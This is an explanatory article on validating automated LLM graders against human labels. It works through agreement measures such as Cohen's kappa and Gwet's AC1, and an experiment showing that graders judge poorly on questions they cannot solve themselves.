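# Why overall agreement between automated graders and humans can hide failure on the questions the grader cannot answer

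## Automated graders and the numbers used to validate them

An automated grader, which researchers usually call an LLM judge, is a language model instructed to grade the answers of another model, the candidate model. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines the practice broadly as using language models to evaluate objects, actions or decisions by rules, criteria or preferences fixed in advance. The practice spread because human experts are slow and expensive, and older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, miss much of what makes an answer good.

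*AMA-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents remember the earlier steps of a long task, uses a typical automated grader, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. The grader receives a question, a reference answer to judge against and a candidate model's answer, with instructions to consider factual correctness, completeness and relevance. It must reply with a single word, yes or no. For example, one question is which object is no longer visible after the agent moves at step 1. The reference answer is a purple box, so if the candidate answers "a yellow box", the correct verdict is no.

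Other graders choose between two answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023), an early systematic study of using language models as graders, distinguished pairwise comparison, where the grader picks the better of two answers or declares a tie, from single-answer grading, where it scores one answer alone. A pairwise grader can be right even when both answers are wrong, because it only has to pick the better one. A single-answer grader has to decide whether the answer meets an absolute standard. Pairwise comparison also scales poorly, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidate models.

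Whether the grader has a reference answer matters even more. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes the standard protocol for factual questions, in which the grader gets a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and should base its verdict on the reference. This is close to checking whether two texts have the same meaning. A reference-free grader sees only the question and the candidate answer. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that such a grader has no source of truth beyond its own ability to solve the question.

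### How researchers validate a grader

Careful researchers compare a sample of a grader's verdicts with human ones before they rely on it. *AMA-Bench* did this with 300 answers from one candidate model, GPT-5.2, taking 50 from each part of the benchmark. At least two people independently labelled each answer, and they could see the question and the reference answer. A majority vote settled disagreements, with a third person joining where necessary, so that each answer had one human consensus label. The grader's verdict matched that label on 278 of the 300 answers (92.67%), which the paper presents as a sign of reliable alignment with human judgment.

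*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) points out that many studies never explicitly measure how well their model's labels match human ones, and that those that do have no established threshold for deciding whether the match is good enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 medical studies that used automated graders. It compared the rates of agreement with experts in 13 of them, which ranged from 0.66 to 0.96 with a median of 0.83.

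Those figures are less comparable than they look because choices at every step of the procedure can change the result. One such choice is how to sample the prompts. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a study of the personal questions people ask chatbots, oversampled rare categories and found 75% agreement between the model and one human expert. Reweighting the same verdicts to match real use, where 64.4% of prompts fall into a single category, raised agreement to 89%.

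Agreement can also depend on what the human labellers see. *LED-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark on engineering drawings, hid the candidate model's identity and the grader's votes from its human reviewer. In the validation for *MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants in conversations with several speakers, the labellers saw the grader's written evidence before giving their own verdict. Seeing that evidence first probably raises agreement. When Zheng and colleagues showed people GPT-4 verdicts that differed from their own, they found the model's verdict reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%.

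Measured agreement also depends on the rule for combining human labels. Li and colleagues describe a grader that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%. According to *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), comparing graders with a pooled label often makes them appear to match or surpass people on items where the human raters disagree.

### The statistics, worked through on one table

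The 300 verdicts from *AMA-Bench* fall into four cells:

| Grader's verdict | Human label: correct | Human label: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 190 | 7 | 197 |
| Incorrect | 15 | 88 | 103 |
| Total | 205 | 95 | 300 |

The agreement rate is the share of items to which the grader and the human give the same label. Here it is (190 + 88) / 300 = 0.927.

Some of that agreement would arise even if the grader paid no attention to the answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With A for the agreement rate and C for the agreement expected by chance, the formula is

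κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

C is calculated from the totals in the margins of the table, assuming that the two sets of verdicts are independent. The grader marks 197 of 300 answers correct (0.657), and the human label is "correct" for 205 (0.683), so both verdicts would be "correct" with probability 0.657 × 0.683 = 0.449. Both would be "incorrect" with probability 0.343 × 0.317 = 0.109. The sum is C = 0.557, after rounding, and kappa is (0.927 − 0.557) / (1 − 0.557) = 0.834. Kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 at complete agreement, so the grader is 83% of the way from chance to complete agreement.

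The same agreement rate can yield different kappas because chance agreement, C, depends on how many answers are correct. *CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write bug-finding programs, also reports an agreement rate of 0.927, over 600 pairs of grader and human verdicts. Its labels are split more evenly between correct and incorrect, so C is 0.506 and kappa is a little higher, at 0.852.

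Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa, is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can be used with more than two raters, and with ratings on a scale as well as categories. With two raters and two categories, it is nearly equal to kappa, and for the table above it is also 0.834.

Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but calculates chance agreement, C, differently. For two categories, C is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average of the two shares marked correct. In the table, q is 0.67, so C is 0.442 and AC1 is 0.869. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, explains that AC1 is meant for cases where kappa is low despite high raw agreement, which happens when one category dominates. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) uses AC1 for this reason. The choice between kappa and AC1 matters less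 when the categories are more balanced. For example, *MSI-Bench* reports 82.6% agreement, a kappa of 0.63 and an AC1 of 0.67.

Researchers disagree about whether AC1 improves on kappa. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) relays an objection by the statisticians Vach and Gerke that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model and so measures something else. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) includes a small example in which the two differ widely. On whether a response contained a faithful description, the grader agreed with the authors on 102 of 105 responses. It had marked every response faithful, so it missed all three inaccuracies the authors found. For those counts, kappa is exactly 0 and AC1 is 0.97. Kappa is the more useful measure for anyone who wants a grader to catch bad answers, because this grader caught none.

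Two error rates show this kind of failure more directly than any agreement coefficient. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers the grader marks correct, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct answers it marks wrong. The *AMA-Bench* grader has a false acceptance rate of 7/95 = 7.4% and a false rejection rate of 15/205 = 7.3%, so it errs at about the same rate in both directions. The grader that passed all 105 responses has a false acceptance rate of 100% and a false rejection rate of 0%.

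Papers often report a grader's errors as shares of all answers, which understates how often it rejects correct answers or accepts wrong ones. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), on legal question answering, the grader agreed with human raters on 88.3% of answers, wrongly rejected 10.8% and wrongly accepted 0.9%. Since 72% of the answers were correct, it rejected 15% of the correct answers and accepted 3.2% of the wrong ones. This grader is strict, so a benchmark that relies on it will make candidate models look worse than they are.

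The opposite bias, towards passing everything, is especially compatible with high agreement. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) had language models check BLiMP, a grammar test made of sentence pairs in which one sentence is supposed to be better. A panel of three model verdicts agreed with the majority of human judges on 94.9% of pairs, slightly more than a panel of five people did (93.4%). But native speakers did not support the benchmark's intended answer on 5.5% of pairs, and the model panel flagged only 1.7% of all pairs. Even if every flag was right, the panel missed more than two thirds of the faulty pairs it was meant to find.

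### Raw agreement and kappa for 21 graders

For current models, raw agreement can be much higher than agreement corrected for chance. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 graders from nine providers on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. One benchmark was MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' set of open-ended questions with human votes on which of two answers is better. The best grader by kappa, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. The gap between the two measures was at least 33.8 percentage points for all 21 graders.

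Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between raw agreement and kappa to chance agreement, but chance explains only a small part of it. With three possible labels (first answer, second answer, tie) in roughly equal numbers, chance agreement is about one third, and a raw rate of 0.849 would give a kappa of about 0.77. Most of the remaining drop probably comes from ties, because the raw figure excludes every comparison that people called a tie, whereas kappa is calculated over all three labels. The effect of ties was already large in 2023, when Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of votes without ties and on 66% once ties counted. With chance agreement at one third, 66% agreement gives a kappa of 0.49, which is about the same as the best graders of 2026.

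So the raw figure of 0.849 is high largely because of what it omits, namely the comparisons that people found too close to call. Where ties play no part the gap shrinks. On RewardBench, a set of pairs with one preferred and one rejected answer, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a raw agreement of 0.956 and a kappa of 0.898, roughly what the chance correction alone would produce. (Norman and colleagues switched off or curtailed the reasoning step of models that have one, so these graders might do better in normal use.)

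High agreement on one set of questions is also weak evidence of high agreement on another. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 graders on MT-Bench by kappa, ahead of GPT-5.4. On JudgeBench, whose labels record objective correctness in areas such as mathematics and coding, it ranked twentieth, with a kappa of 0.283 and a raw agreement of 0.664.

### Agreement with people and correctness

All of these statistics compare the grader with people. Calderon and colleagues say explicitly that they use the collective judgment of several annotators in place of true labels, which are expensive and often unobtainable. On matters of taste, such as which of two travel posts reads better, there may be no truth beyond human judgment. On a question with a right answer, a grader that agrees with the human label is correct only if the label is. If the label is wrong, a grader that repeats the error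 is rated above one that gets the answer right.

If a grader agrees with the human label on 90% of answers and 5% of the human labels are wrong, the grader's accuracy could be anywhere from 85% to 95%. It is 85% if the grader repeats all the human mistakes and 95% if it avoids them all. The agreement rate is the same in both cases, and no statistic computed from the same table can distinguish them. The grader in *MSI-Bench* agrees with people more often than they agree with one another (82.6% against 79.3%), but for the same reason this is weak evidence that the grader is more accurate than they are. It may be closer to the truth than a typical annotator, or it may just share the most common error.

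Even with perfect human labels, a single agreement figure averages over questions the grader could have answered itself and questions it could not. Overall agreement can be 90% while the grader's verdicts on the questions it could not answer are little better than guesses.

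## An experiment that split agreement by whether the grader knew the answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, measured how much a grader's reliability depends on knowing the answer. Six language models answered 200 questions, people marked the answers, and five of the same models then graded them. Because people had also marked each grader's own answers, the researchers could calculate its agreement with the human marks separately for the questions it had answered correctly and those it had not.

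The gap was large. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, chose between pairs of answers with its own answer as the reference. Its kappa with the human labels was 0.86 on questions it had solved and 0.16 on questions it had not. With a human-written reference, kappa on the unsolved questions was 0.83. (These figures and those below come from the revised version of April 2026.)

### The questions and the human labels

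Most of the questions came from BFF-Bench, a new set of 160 business and finance questions that nine analysts at a financial services company wrote as 80 two-part conversations. Each question and its reference answer took about an hour to write, clean and verify. One conversation begins with a question about how an accounting standard treats short or low-value leases. The follow-up question is how a two-year telephone lease that starts on April 1, with payments of $3,000, $9,000 and $9,000, affects the accounts at the end of December. The reference answer spreads the $21,000 evenly over two years, which gives an expense of $7,875 for the first nine months. Since the company has paid only $3,000 so far, it must record a further $4,875. Reporting only the $3,000 payment as the expense would be a plausible mistake.

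The other 40 questions came from the mathematics and reasoning categories of MT-Bench, where answers tend to be clearly right or wrong.

The six candidate models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Phi-4, Yi 1.5 34B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 2B. Each answered every question once, for a total of 1,200 answers. GPT-4o answered 68% of the finance questions correctly, and Gemma, the weakest, answered 35%. Llama did best on the MT-Bench questions, with 85% correct.

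Three people labelled each answer "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure". They could look things up but not ask a chatbot, and they marked an answer incorrect if any intermediate step was wrong, even if the final figure was right. Krumdick and colleagues dropped the 14% of answers for which there was no consensus or the consensus was "not sure". One example in the public release of the labels for *No Free Labels* is a GPT-4o answer in a conversation about pension plans, which received one "correct" and two "not sure" labels. The team used the remaining 1,036 answers for grading one at a time, and also built 604 pairs from them, each with one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question.

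### Five graders and three kinds of reference

All the candidate models also served as graders except Gemma, which too often failed to produce a verdict in the required format. A grader could reason in writing before giving its verdict, and the majority verdict from five runs counted as its decision. When comparing two answers, each grader saw them in both orders, and a choice that changed with the order counted as a tie.

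Each grader worked under three conditions: with no reference, with its own answer to the question as the reference, and with the human-written reference. The last two conditions used identical instructions, which stated that the reference was always correct.

These are the kappas for pairs, with the paper's intervals (0.16 ± 0.08 means a range from 0.08 to 0.24):

| Grader | Questions | No reference | Own answer | Human-written |
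|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | solved | 0.78 ± 0.02 | 0.86 ± 0.02 | 0.92 ± 0.02 |
| | unsolved | 0.30 ± 0.09 | 0.16 ± 0.08 | 0.83 ± 0.06 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | solved | 0.79 ± 0.03 | 0.86 ± 0.03 | 0.93 ± 0.02 |
| | unsolved | 0.39 ± 0.06 | 0.35 ± 0.07 | 0.92 ± 0.03 |
| Phi-4 | solved | 0.67 ± 0.07 | 0.88 ± 0.04 | 0.91 ± 0.04 |
| | unsolved | −0.08 ± 0.09 | −0.08 ± 0.10 | 0.75 ± 0.06 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | solved | 0.65 ± 0.05 | 0.69 ± 0.04 | 0.78 ± 0.04 |
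| | unsolved | 0.21 ± 0.07 | 0.14 ± 0.07 | 0.63 ± 0.06 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | solved | 0.31 ± 0.12 | 0.53 ± 0.12 | 0.77 ± 0.09 |
| | unsolved | 0.13 ± 0.09 | 0.02 ± 0.09 | 0.56 ± 0.08 |

And these are the kappas for single answers:

| Grader | Questions | No reference | Own answer | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | solved | 0.46 ± 0.07 | 0.52 ± 0.06 | 0.59 ± 0.06 |
| | unsolved | 0.16 ± 0.14 | 0.13 ± 0.14 | 0.81 ± 0.13 |
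| Llama | solved | 0.61 ± 0.08 | 0.54 ± 0.08 | 0.73 ± 0.07 |
| | unsolved | 0.13 ± 0.06 | 0.23 ± 0.10 | 0.69 ± 0.09 |
| Phi-4 | solved | 0.48 ± 0.09 | 0.47 ± 0.07 | 0.67 ± 0.07 |
| | unsolved | 0.03 ± 0.05 | 0.02 ± 0.12 | 0.56 ± 0.12 |
| Qwen | solved | 0.31 ± 0.11 | 0.37 ± 0.09 | 0.54 ± 0.09 |
| | unsolved | 0.08 ± 0.07 | 0.21 ± 0.10 | 0.56 ± 0.08 |
| Yi | solved | 0.23 ± 0.11 | 0.29 ± 0.08 | 0.43 ± 0.09 |
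| | unsolved | 0.18 ± 0.09 | 0.14 ± 0.10 | 0.65 ± 0.08 |

### The drop on unsolved questions

A grader that guesses between two answers is right half the time, so kappa for pairs is easy to convert to accuracy. Ignoring ties, a kappa of 0.86 means that GPT-4o picked the correct answer in about 93% of pairs, and 0.16 means about 58%. With its own answer as the reference, Phi-4 had a kappa of 0.88 on solved questions and −0.08 on unsolved ones, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

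An overall score hides this. The paper also reports F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is not corrected for chance. Guessing on these pairs would give an F1 of about 0.5. With its own answer as the reference, GPT-4o had an overall F1 of 0.86, which most people would accept as a good validation result. Its F1 was 0.94 on the questions it had solved but 0.54 on those it had not.

When given their own answers as references, all five graders got better at grading pairs of answers to questions they had solved. None improved on unsolved questions, and GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.30 to 0.16. This is what one would expect if graders mostly follow the reference they get, since their own answers are correct on solved questions and wrong on unsolved ones. The effect was less regular when they graded single answers. Llama, for instance, did slightly worse on solved questions with its own answer than with no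 reference, and slightly better on unsolved ones.

Single answers were generally harder to grade than pairs. Without a reference, GPT-4o's agreement reached only 0.46 on the questions it had solved, and no grader exceeded 0.18 on questions it had not solved. Pairs were easier partly because each contained exactly one correct answer, and a large difference in quality between the two answers could reveal which one it was. In real use, both answers may be right or both may be wrong.

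For single answers, the overall kappa can be higher than the kappa in either group. Yi without a reference had a kappa of 0.38 overall, but 0.23 on solved questions and 0.18 on unsolved ones. This can happen because the share of correct answers differs between the two groups.

Krumdick and colleagues also tried 13 other automatic methods on the pairs. The best, with a kappa of 0.44, was a reward model, which is a language model trained to predict which answer people will prefer. Word-overlap measures reached at most 0.28. Every grader given a human-written reference did better than all 13 methods, but without one, some graders did no better than the word-overlap measures.

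### Results that fit less well

The drop is less clear in some cases. When Yi graded single answers without a reference, its kappa was 0.23 on solved questions and 0.18 on unsolved ones, a difference well within the margin of error. Yi's agreement was already so low on questions it had solved that it could not fall much further. When Qwen graded with its own answer as the reference, kappa fell from 0.37 to 0.21, but the intervals overlap.

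These exceptions are probably not strong evidence against the general pattern. Krumdick and colleagues repeated the single-answer test with a second set of instructions, written from scratch, and Yi's kappas without a reference became 0.25 on solved questions and 0.05 on unsolved ones. Qwen's kappas with its own answer barely changed (0.37 and 0.23). GPT-4o's results were nearly the same under both sets of instructions, and its kappas with its own answer were 0.53 and 0.10 under the second.

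When the graders of single answers had the human-written reference, GPT-4o agreed with people more on the questions it had failed (a kappa of 0.81) than on those it had solved (0.59). Yi showed the same pattern (0.65 against 0.43). This is more likely because kappa depends on the share of correct answers, which is presumably higher on the questions a grader solved, than because failing a question makes a model better at grading it. GPT-4o's F1 was almost the same in both groups, at 0.86 and 0.84.

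If differing shares of correct answers can produce a gap in that direction, they could also account for part of the drop without a reference. But they cannot account for most of the evidence. The drop is also large for pairs, where the share is the same in both groups because every pair contains one correct and one incorrect answer. And changing only the reference raises GPT-4o's kappa on single answers to unsolved questions from 0.13 to 0.81, while the answers and human labels stay the same.

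### A weak grader with a good reference

Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a small model with human-written references can grade better than a large model without them. This holds for single answers. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen had an overall kappa of 0.63 when given human references, while GPT-4o had 0.52 when given its own answers as references and 0.47 with no reference. The second set of instructions gave almost identical numbers.

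For pairs, Qwen had no such advantage. Its overall F1 with human references was 0.85, against 0.86 for GPT-4o with its own answers. Qwen scored slightly higher than GPT-4o with no reference (0.82), but the intervals overlap. Yi with human references reached 0.81, below GPT-4o with its own answers. On this evidence, the advice to spend money on references and save on the grader is safer for single-answer grading than for pairwise comparison. The choice also depends on the questions being graded, because GPT-4o's good average for pairs came from the questions it could solve, whereas Qwen with human references still had a kappa of 0.63 on the questions it had failed itself.

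### Wrong, random and verified references

A human-written reference might help because it is correct, or because of something else about it, such as its style or level of detail. To find out, Krumdick and colleagues compared five conditions on the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly. They took GPT-4o's answers to these questions, which people had marked correct, as "verified" references. They made wrong references by editing the human-written ones so that the style stayed the same but the final answer changed. Random references were correct answers to some other question. The kappas combine all five graders:

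| Reference | Solved by the grader | Unsolved by the grader | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.74 ± 0.06 | 0.57 ± 0.08 | 0.69 ± 0.06 |
| GPT-4o, verified | 0.66 ± 0.07 | 0.52 ± 0.09 | 0.61 ± 0.07 |
| None | 0.56 ± 0.08 | 0.22 ± 0.09 | 0.46 ± 0.08 |
| Random | 0.47 ± 0.08 | 0.09 ± 0.10 | 0.50 ± 0.08 |
| Wrong | 0.22 ± 0.06 | 0.24 ± 0.09 | 0.21 ± 0.06 |

Correct references written by a model did nearly as well as those written by people, and wrong references in a human style did far worse than either, so correctness matters more than human authorship. The remaining difference between 0.69 and 0.61 may not reflect the quality of the references, because the human labellers saw the human-written reference and were told to mark as if it were correct. A grader given the same text has an advantage in predicting their labels.

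The wrong references lowered agreement on questions the grader had solved, where kappa was 0.22, compared with 0.56 with no reference. They made no visible difference on questions the grader had not solved. The wrong references caused few false acceptances but many false rejections, because graders marked correct answers as wrong for contradicting the reference. A random reference did not have this effect, presumably because a grader can easily see that it belongs to another question.

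A grader that strictly followed a wrong reference would reject nearly every answer, and its kappa would be about 0. The graders scored higher mostly because they made mistakes, such as writing that an answer matched the reference when it did not. But GPT-4o sometimes rejected the reference. For a question about the difference between annuities and individual retirement accounts, the wrong reference had swapped the two definitions. GPT-4o wrote that the reference was inaccurate and marked the answer correct, despite its instructions. Krumdick and colleagues saw this several times, and only with GPT-4o.

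Deference seems to be the more common response. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) tested models on marking answers to physics questions from school exams and textbooks. Giving the models a deliberately false solution made their marking less accurate in every case, and some correct student answers got almost no marks.

References can also be wrong unintentionally. MT-Bench gives its graders reference answers, written by GPT-4, for mathematics and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues checked all 40 and found that 15 were either incorrect or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). Because of a sign error, the reference gives an area of 0 and states that there is no triangle. The correct area is 3, and a grader that relied on the reference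 would mark that answer wrong. Krumdick and colleagues corrected all 15 references before running their own experiment.

They recommend that anyone using reference answers at least have people verify them, which is cheaper than having people write them. The test supports this for questions that some model can already answer, since it used only questions GPT-4o had got right. It doesn't show what to do when no model produces a correct answer to verify.

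### Graders marking their own answers

The graders accepted wrong answers more often when the answers were their own. The difference appeared with every kind of reference and was especially large when the grader had no reference or had its own answer as the reference. Human-written references reduced both the errors and the difference. Krumdick and colleagues interpret the pattern as self-preference, a known tendency of models to overrate their own output.

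Part of the difference between how a grader judges its own wrong answers and those of other models may have a simpler cause than a preference for its own writing. The grader's own wrong answers are all to questions it could not solve, while other models' wrong answers are to a mix of questions it could and could not solve. A grader that judges poorly on unsolved questions would therefore show the same difference even if it did not favor its own writing. Comparing how it judges its own and other models' answers on unsolved questions alone would separate the two explanations.

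### How far the results carry

The experiment covers finance questions and a small set of mathematics and reasoning problems, and Krumdick and colleagues note that other fields may behave differently. The groups of unsolved questions are also small, especially for GPT-4o, the best grader. It failed at most 61 of the 200 questions, and that count includes answers on which the labellers reached no verdict. Because the group is so small, GPT-4o's kappa of 0.16 for single answers without a reference has a wide range, from 0.02 to 0.30.

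The paper's intervals for pairs look too narrow. Even if GPT-4o's kappa of 0.86 came from all 604 pairs, sampling error alone would give a conventional 95% interval of about ± 0.04, yet the paper reports ± 0.02 from only some of those pairs. If the intervals were twice as wide, the drop from 0.86 to 0.16 would still be clear, but it would be uncertain whether using GPT-4o's own answer as a reference lowered agreement on unsolved questions (0.16 against 0.30).

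The split is somewhat noisy because each model answered each question only once, with some randomness. A model may have failed a question it usually solves, which would put a question it can handle as a grader into the unsolved group. For graders without a reference, the real gap may therefore be wider than the measured one.

The results for human-written references also call for some caution. The labellers had to treat the reference as correct, so high agreement in that condition means that they and the grader applied the same key in the same way, whether or not the key was right. The references went through repeated checks, but at least one still contains an error. It gives 183,160,000 divided by 550,750,000 as 33.24% instead of 33.26%, which is harmless here because the reference allows rounding to 33%.

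All the models in the experiment date from 2024 or earlier. A current model would probably solve many of the questions GPT-4o failed, which would shrink the unsolved group on this benchmark, but researchers now use graders on much harder questions. Studies from 2026 repeat parts of the experiment with newer models. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) had models grade 4,530 answers to questions about perovskite solar cells. Without the answer key, Qwen3-14B, a newer model of moderate size, had a kappa of 0.087, which is close to chance, and accepted 45.7% of the wrong answers. Another grader had a kappa of 0.557 without the key. These figures pool all the questions, so they confirm that graders can fail badly without an answer key, but not that the errors fall on the questions a grader cannot solve.

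Newer evidence on whether reference answers help weak graders is more favourable than the original experiment's results for pairs. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested 14 "decision models", meant as fast replacements for ordinary graders, on the pairs in JudgeBench. With a reference answer, eleven of them chose correctly in 90.3% to 93.4% of cases, statistically indistinguishable from Anthropic's much larger Opus.

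## How averaging conceals errors confined to some of the questions

In the experiment by Krumdick and colleagues, GPT-4o got a respectable overall score because it had solved most of the questions, and its good verdicts on those outweighed its near-guesses on the rest. Overall agreement is a weighted mean of the agreement in each group of questions, or stratum. If u is the share of graded answers that belong to questions the grader failed to solve, then

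overall agreement = (1 − u) × agreement on solved questions + u × agreement on unsolved questions

Suppose a grader matches the human label on 95% of answers to questions it solved and on 55% of answers to questions it did not, and that 80% of the answers are to questions it solved. Overall agreement is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.87. Most readers of a validation study would accept 87%, even though the grader does little better than a coin toss on a fifth of the answers, which account for 9 of every 13 disagreements.

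Working backwards from the overall figure gives only very loose limits. If all we know is that agreement is 87% and that a fifth of the answers are to unsolved questions, agreement on those could be anywhere from 35% (if the grader makes no mistakes elsewhere) to 100%. On a group that makes up 13% of the answers or less, the grader could be wrong every time. In the validation of the *AMA-Bench* grader, all 22 disagreements could lie among just 44 of the 300 answers, and the agreement rate would still be 92.67%. (That grader had reference answers, which makes such a concentration less likely.)

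*SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect the norms of research integrity, contains a milder case. Two graders, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, gave the same verdict on 96.3% of about 20,500 responses. The prompts came in five framings, and agreement was lowest, at 92.4%, for the "covert" framing. If the framings are about equally common, the graders disagreed on 7.6% of responses to covert prompts and about 2.7% of the others. Human annotators also agreed least on the covert prompts, so those responses may simply be harder for anyone to classify.

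Pooling agreement across different kinds of label can hide errors in the same way as pooling across questions. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, used automated graders to assign six labels to responses about politically sensitive images, including whether the model refused to answer and whether it adopted the government's framing. The graders' pooled agreement with human experts was 89.2%. A refusal is presumably much easier to recognise than a slanted description. If the six labels counted equally, agreement on one could be as low as 35% with perfect agreement on the other five. Yang and colleagues themselves consider separate agreement figures for each label necessary for a credible validation.

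### The same grader on a harder test

The share of unsolved questions depends on the test as well as the grader. If the grader in the example fails to solve 60% of the questions on a harder test, its overall agreement is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.71. That is 16 percentage points lower than before, even though its agreement within each group of questions is unchanged. Each further 10 percentage points of unsolved questions lowers overall agreement by 4 points, because the grader's agreement differs by 40 points between the two groups. If its agreement were the same in both groups, the share of unsolved questions would not affect overall agreement.

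A team that validates a grader on an older benchmark cannot assume the same agreement rate on a harder replacement. If it knows how many of the new questions the grader solves, it can estimate the new rate by reweighting the old rates for solved and unsolved questions, much as *LLMs as Oracles* did. This estimate may be too high because it assumes that agreement within each group stays the same, and the solved questions on a harder test probably include more that the grader only just managed to solve.

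Two of the graders that Norman and colleagues tested may illustrate this. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o had a raw agreement of 0.832 and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.848, but on JudgeBench GPT-4o fell to 0.667 while Opus rose to 0.956. A plausible reason for GPT-4o's fall is that it could solve fewer of the questions than Opus, a much newer model. This cannot fully explain the change between benchmarks, because they use different kinds of labels.

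### Pooled kappa can exceed the kappa of every group

Overall agreement at least has to lie between the agreement rates of the groups. Kappa does not. Take 100 answers to solved questions and 100 to unsolved ones:

| Questions | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 86 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Unsolved | 12 | 8 | 24 | 56 | 0.68 | 0.23 |
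| All | 98 | 12 | 30 | 60 | 0.79 | 0.57 |

Overall agreement is 0.79, the mean of 0.90 and 0.68. But the pooled kappa of 0.57 is far above the kappa in either group.

The difference comes from chance agreement, which is 0.836 for the solved questions and 0.584 for the unsolved ones, an average of 0.71. When we combine the groups, the grader accepts 64% of all answers and people mark 55% correct, so chance agreement is 0.64 × 0.55 + 0.36 × 0.45 = 0.514. Observed agreement stays the same while chance agreement drops, so kappa goes up.

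Chance agreement drops because the groups have different base rates. People mark 90% of the answers correct in the solved group and 20% in the unsolved group, while the grader accepts 92% and 36%. Knowing which group an answer belongs to is therefore enough to predict both verdicts fairly well. Pooled kappa counts the resulting agreement as beyond chance, although it doesn't reflect any ability to tell a right answer to a question from a wrong one.

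The size of the effect has an exact formula. Let p be the grader's acceptance rate in a group, q the share of answers that people mark correct, C the chance agreement and w the group's share of all answers. Since C = 1 − p − q + 2pq, combining the groups lowers average chance agreement by twice the covariance of p and q across the groups. Then

pooled κ = [Σ w(1 − C)κ + 2 Cov(p, q)] / [Σ w(1 − C) + 2 Cov(p, q)]

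When the covariance is positive, pooled kappa is a weighted mean of the group kappas and the number 1, which has weight 2 Cov(p, q). In the example, that weight is 0.196, or 40% of the total. Without it, the result would be 0.28, between the group kappas of 0.23 and 0.39. A negative covariance, which occurs when the grader accepts more answers in the group where fewer are correct, lowers pooled kappa.

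In an extreme case, a grader could ignore the answers, accepting everything in the solved group and rejecting everything in the unsolved group. On the same 200 answers, its kappa would be 0 in each group, but its pooled agreement would be 0.85 and its pooled kappa 0.70, better than the grader in the table. It would be useless for a benchmark where every candidate model answers the same questions, because all the models would get the same score.

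The same effect probably explains why GPT-4o's weak grading of unsolved questions did not show in its overall kappa when it graded single answers without a reference. Its kappa was 0.16 on those questions and 0.46 on solved ones, but 0.47 overall.

### The link to Simpson's paradox

In Simpson's paradox, a pattern that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. The grader that ignores the answers produces a similar effect, because its verdicts are unrelated to the human labels within each group but strongly related to them overall. Both effects come from a third variable that is linked to the two being compared. Here, whether the grader solved the question is linked to both its verdicts and the human labels.

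Averaging agreement rates of 95% and 55% to get 87% doesn't reverse any result, and the 87% figure correctly describes the whole set. It is misleading only when applied to an individual question or to another test.

The grader with higher agreement on each type of question can have lower agreement overall, but only if the two graders are tested on different mixes of questions. Suppose grader X agrees with people on 95% of answers to questions it can solve and 55% of answers to those it can't, while grader Y agrees on 85% and 50%. If X can solve 40% of the questions in its validation set and Y can solve 80% of those in its own, X's overall agreement is 71% and Y's is 78%. If the validation sets are different and both graders can solve the same questions, X is the better grader despite its lower overall agreement.

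But if X and Y took the same test, the overall figures are right. Y agrees with people more often on identical answers because it solved twice as many of the questions. X leads within each group because the "solved" and "unsolved" groups contain different questions for each grader. Splitting questions by whether a grader solved them is a good way to find where that grader fails, but a fair comparison of two graders must use the same groups for both.

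### Kappa at extreme base rates

Differences in base rates between groups can inflate kappa, but a base rate near 0% or 100% in the whole set lowers it, sometimes sharply, even when raw agreement stays high. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this second effect, often called the kappa paradox, in 1990.

Consider a grader that wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers and wrongly accepts 10% of incorrect ones. It agrees with the human label 90% of the time whatever the base rate, but kappa changes a great deal:

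| Share of answers that are correct | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| 99% | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.89 |

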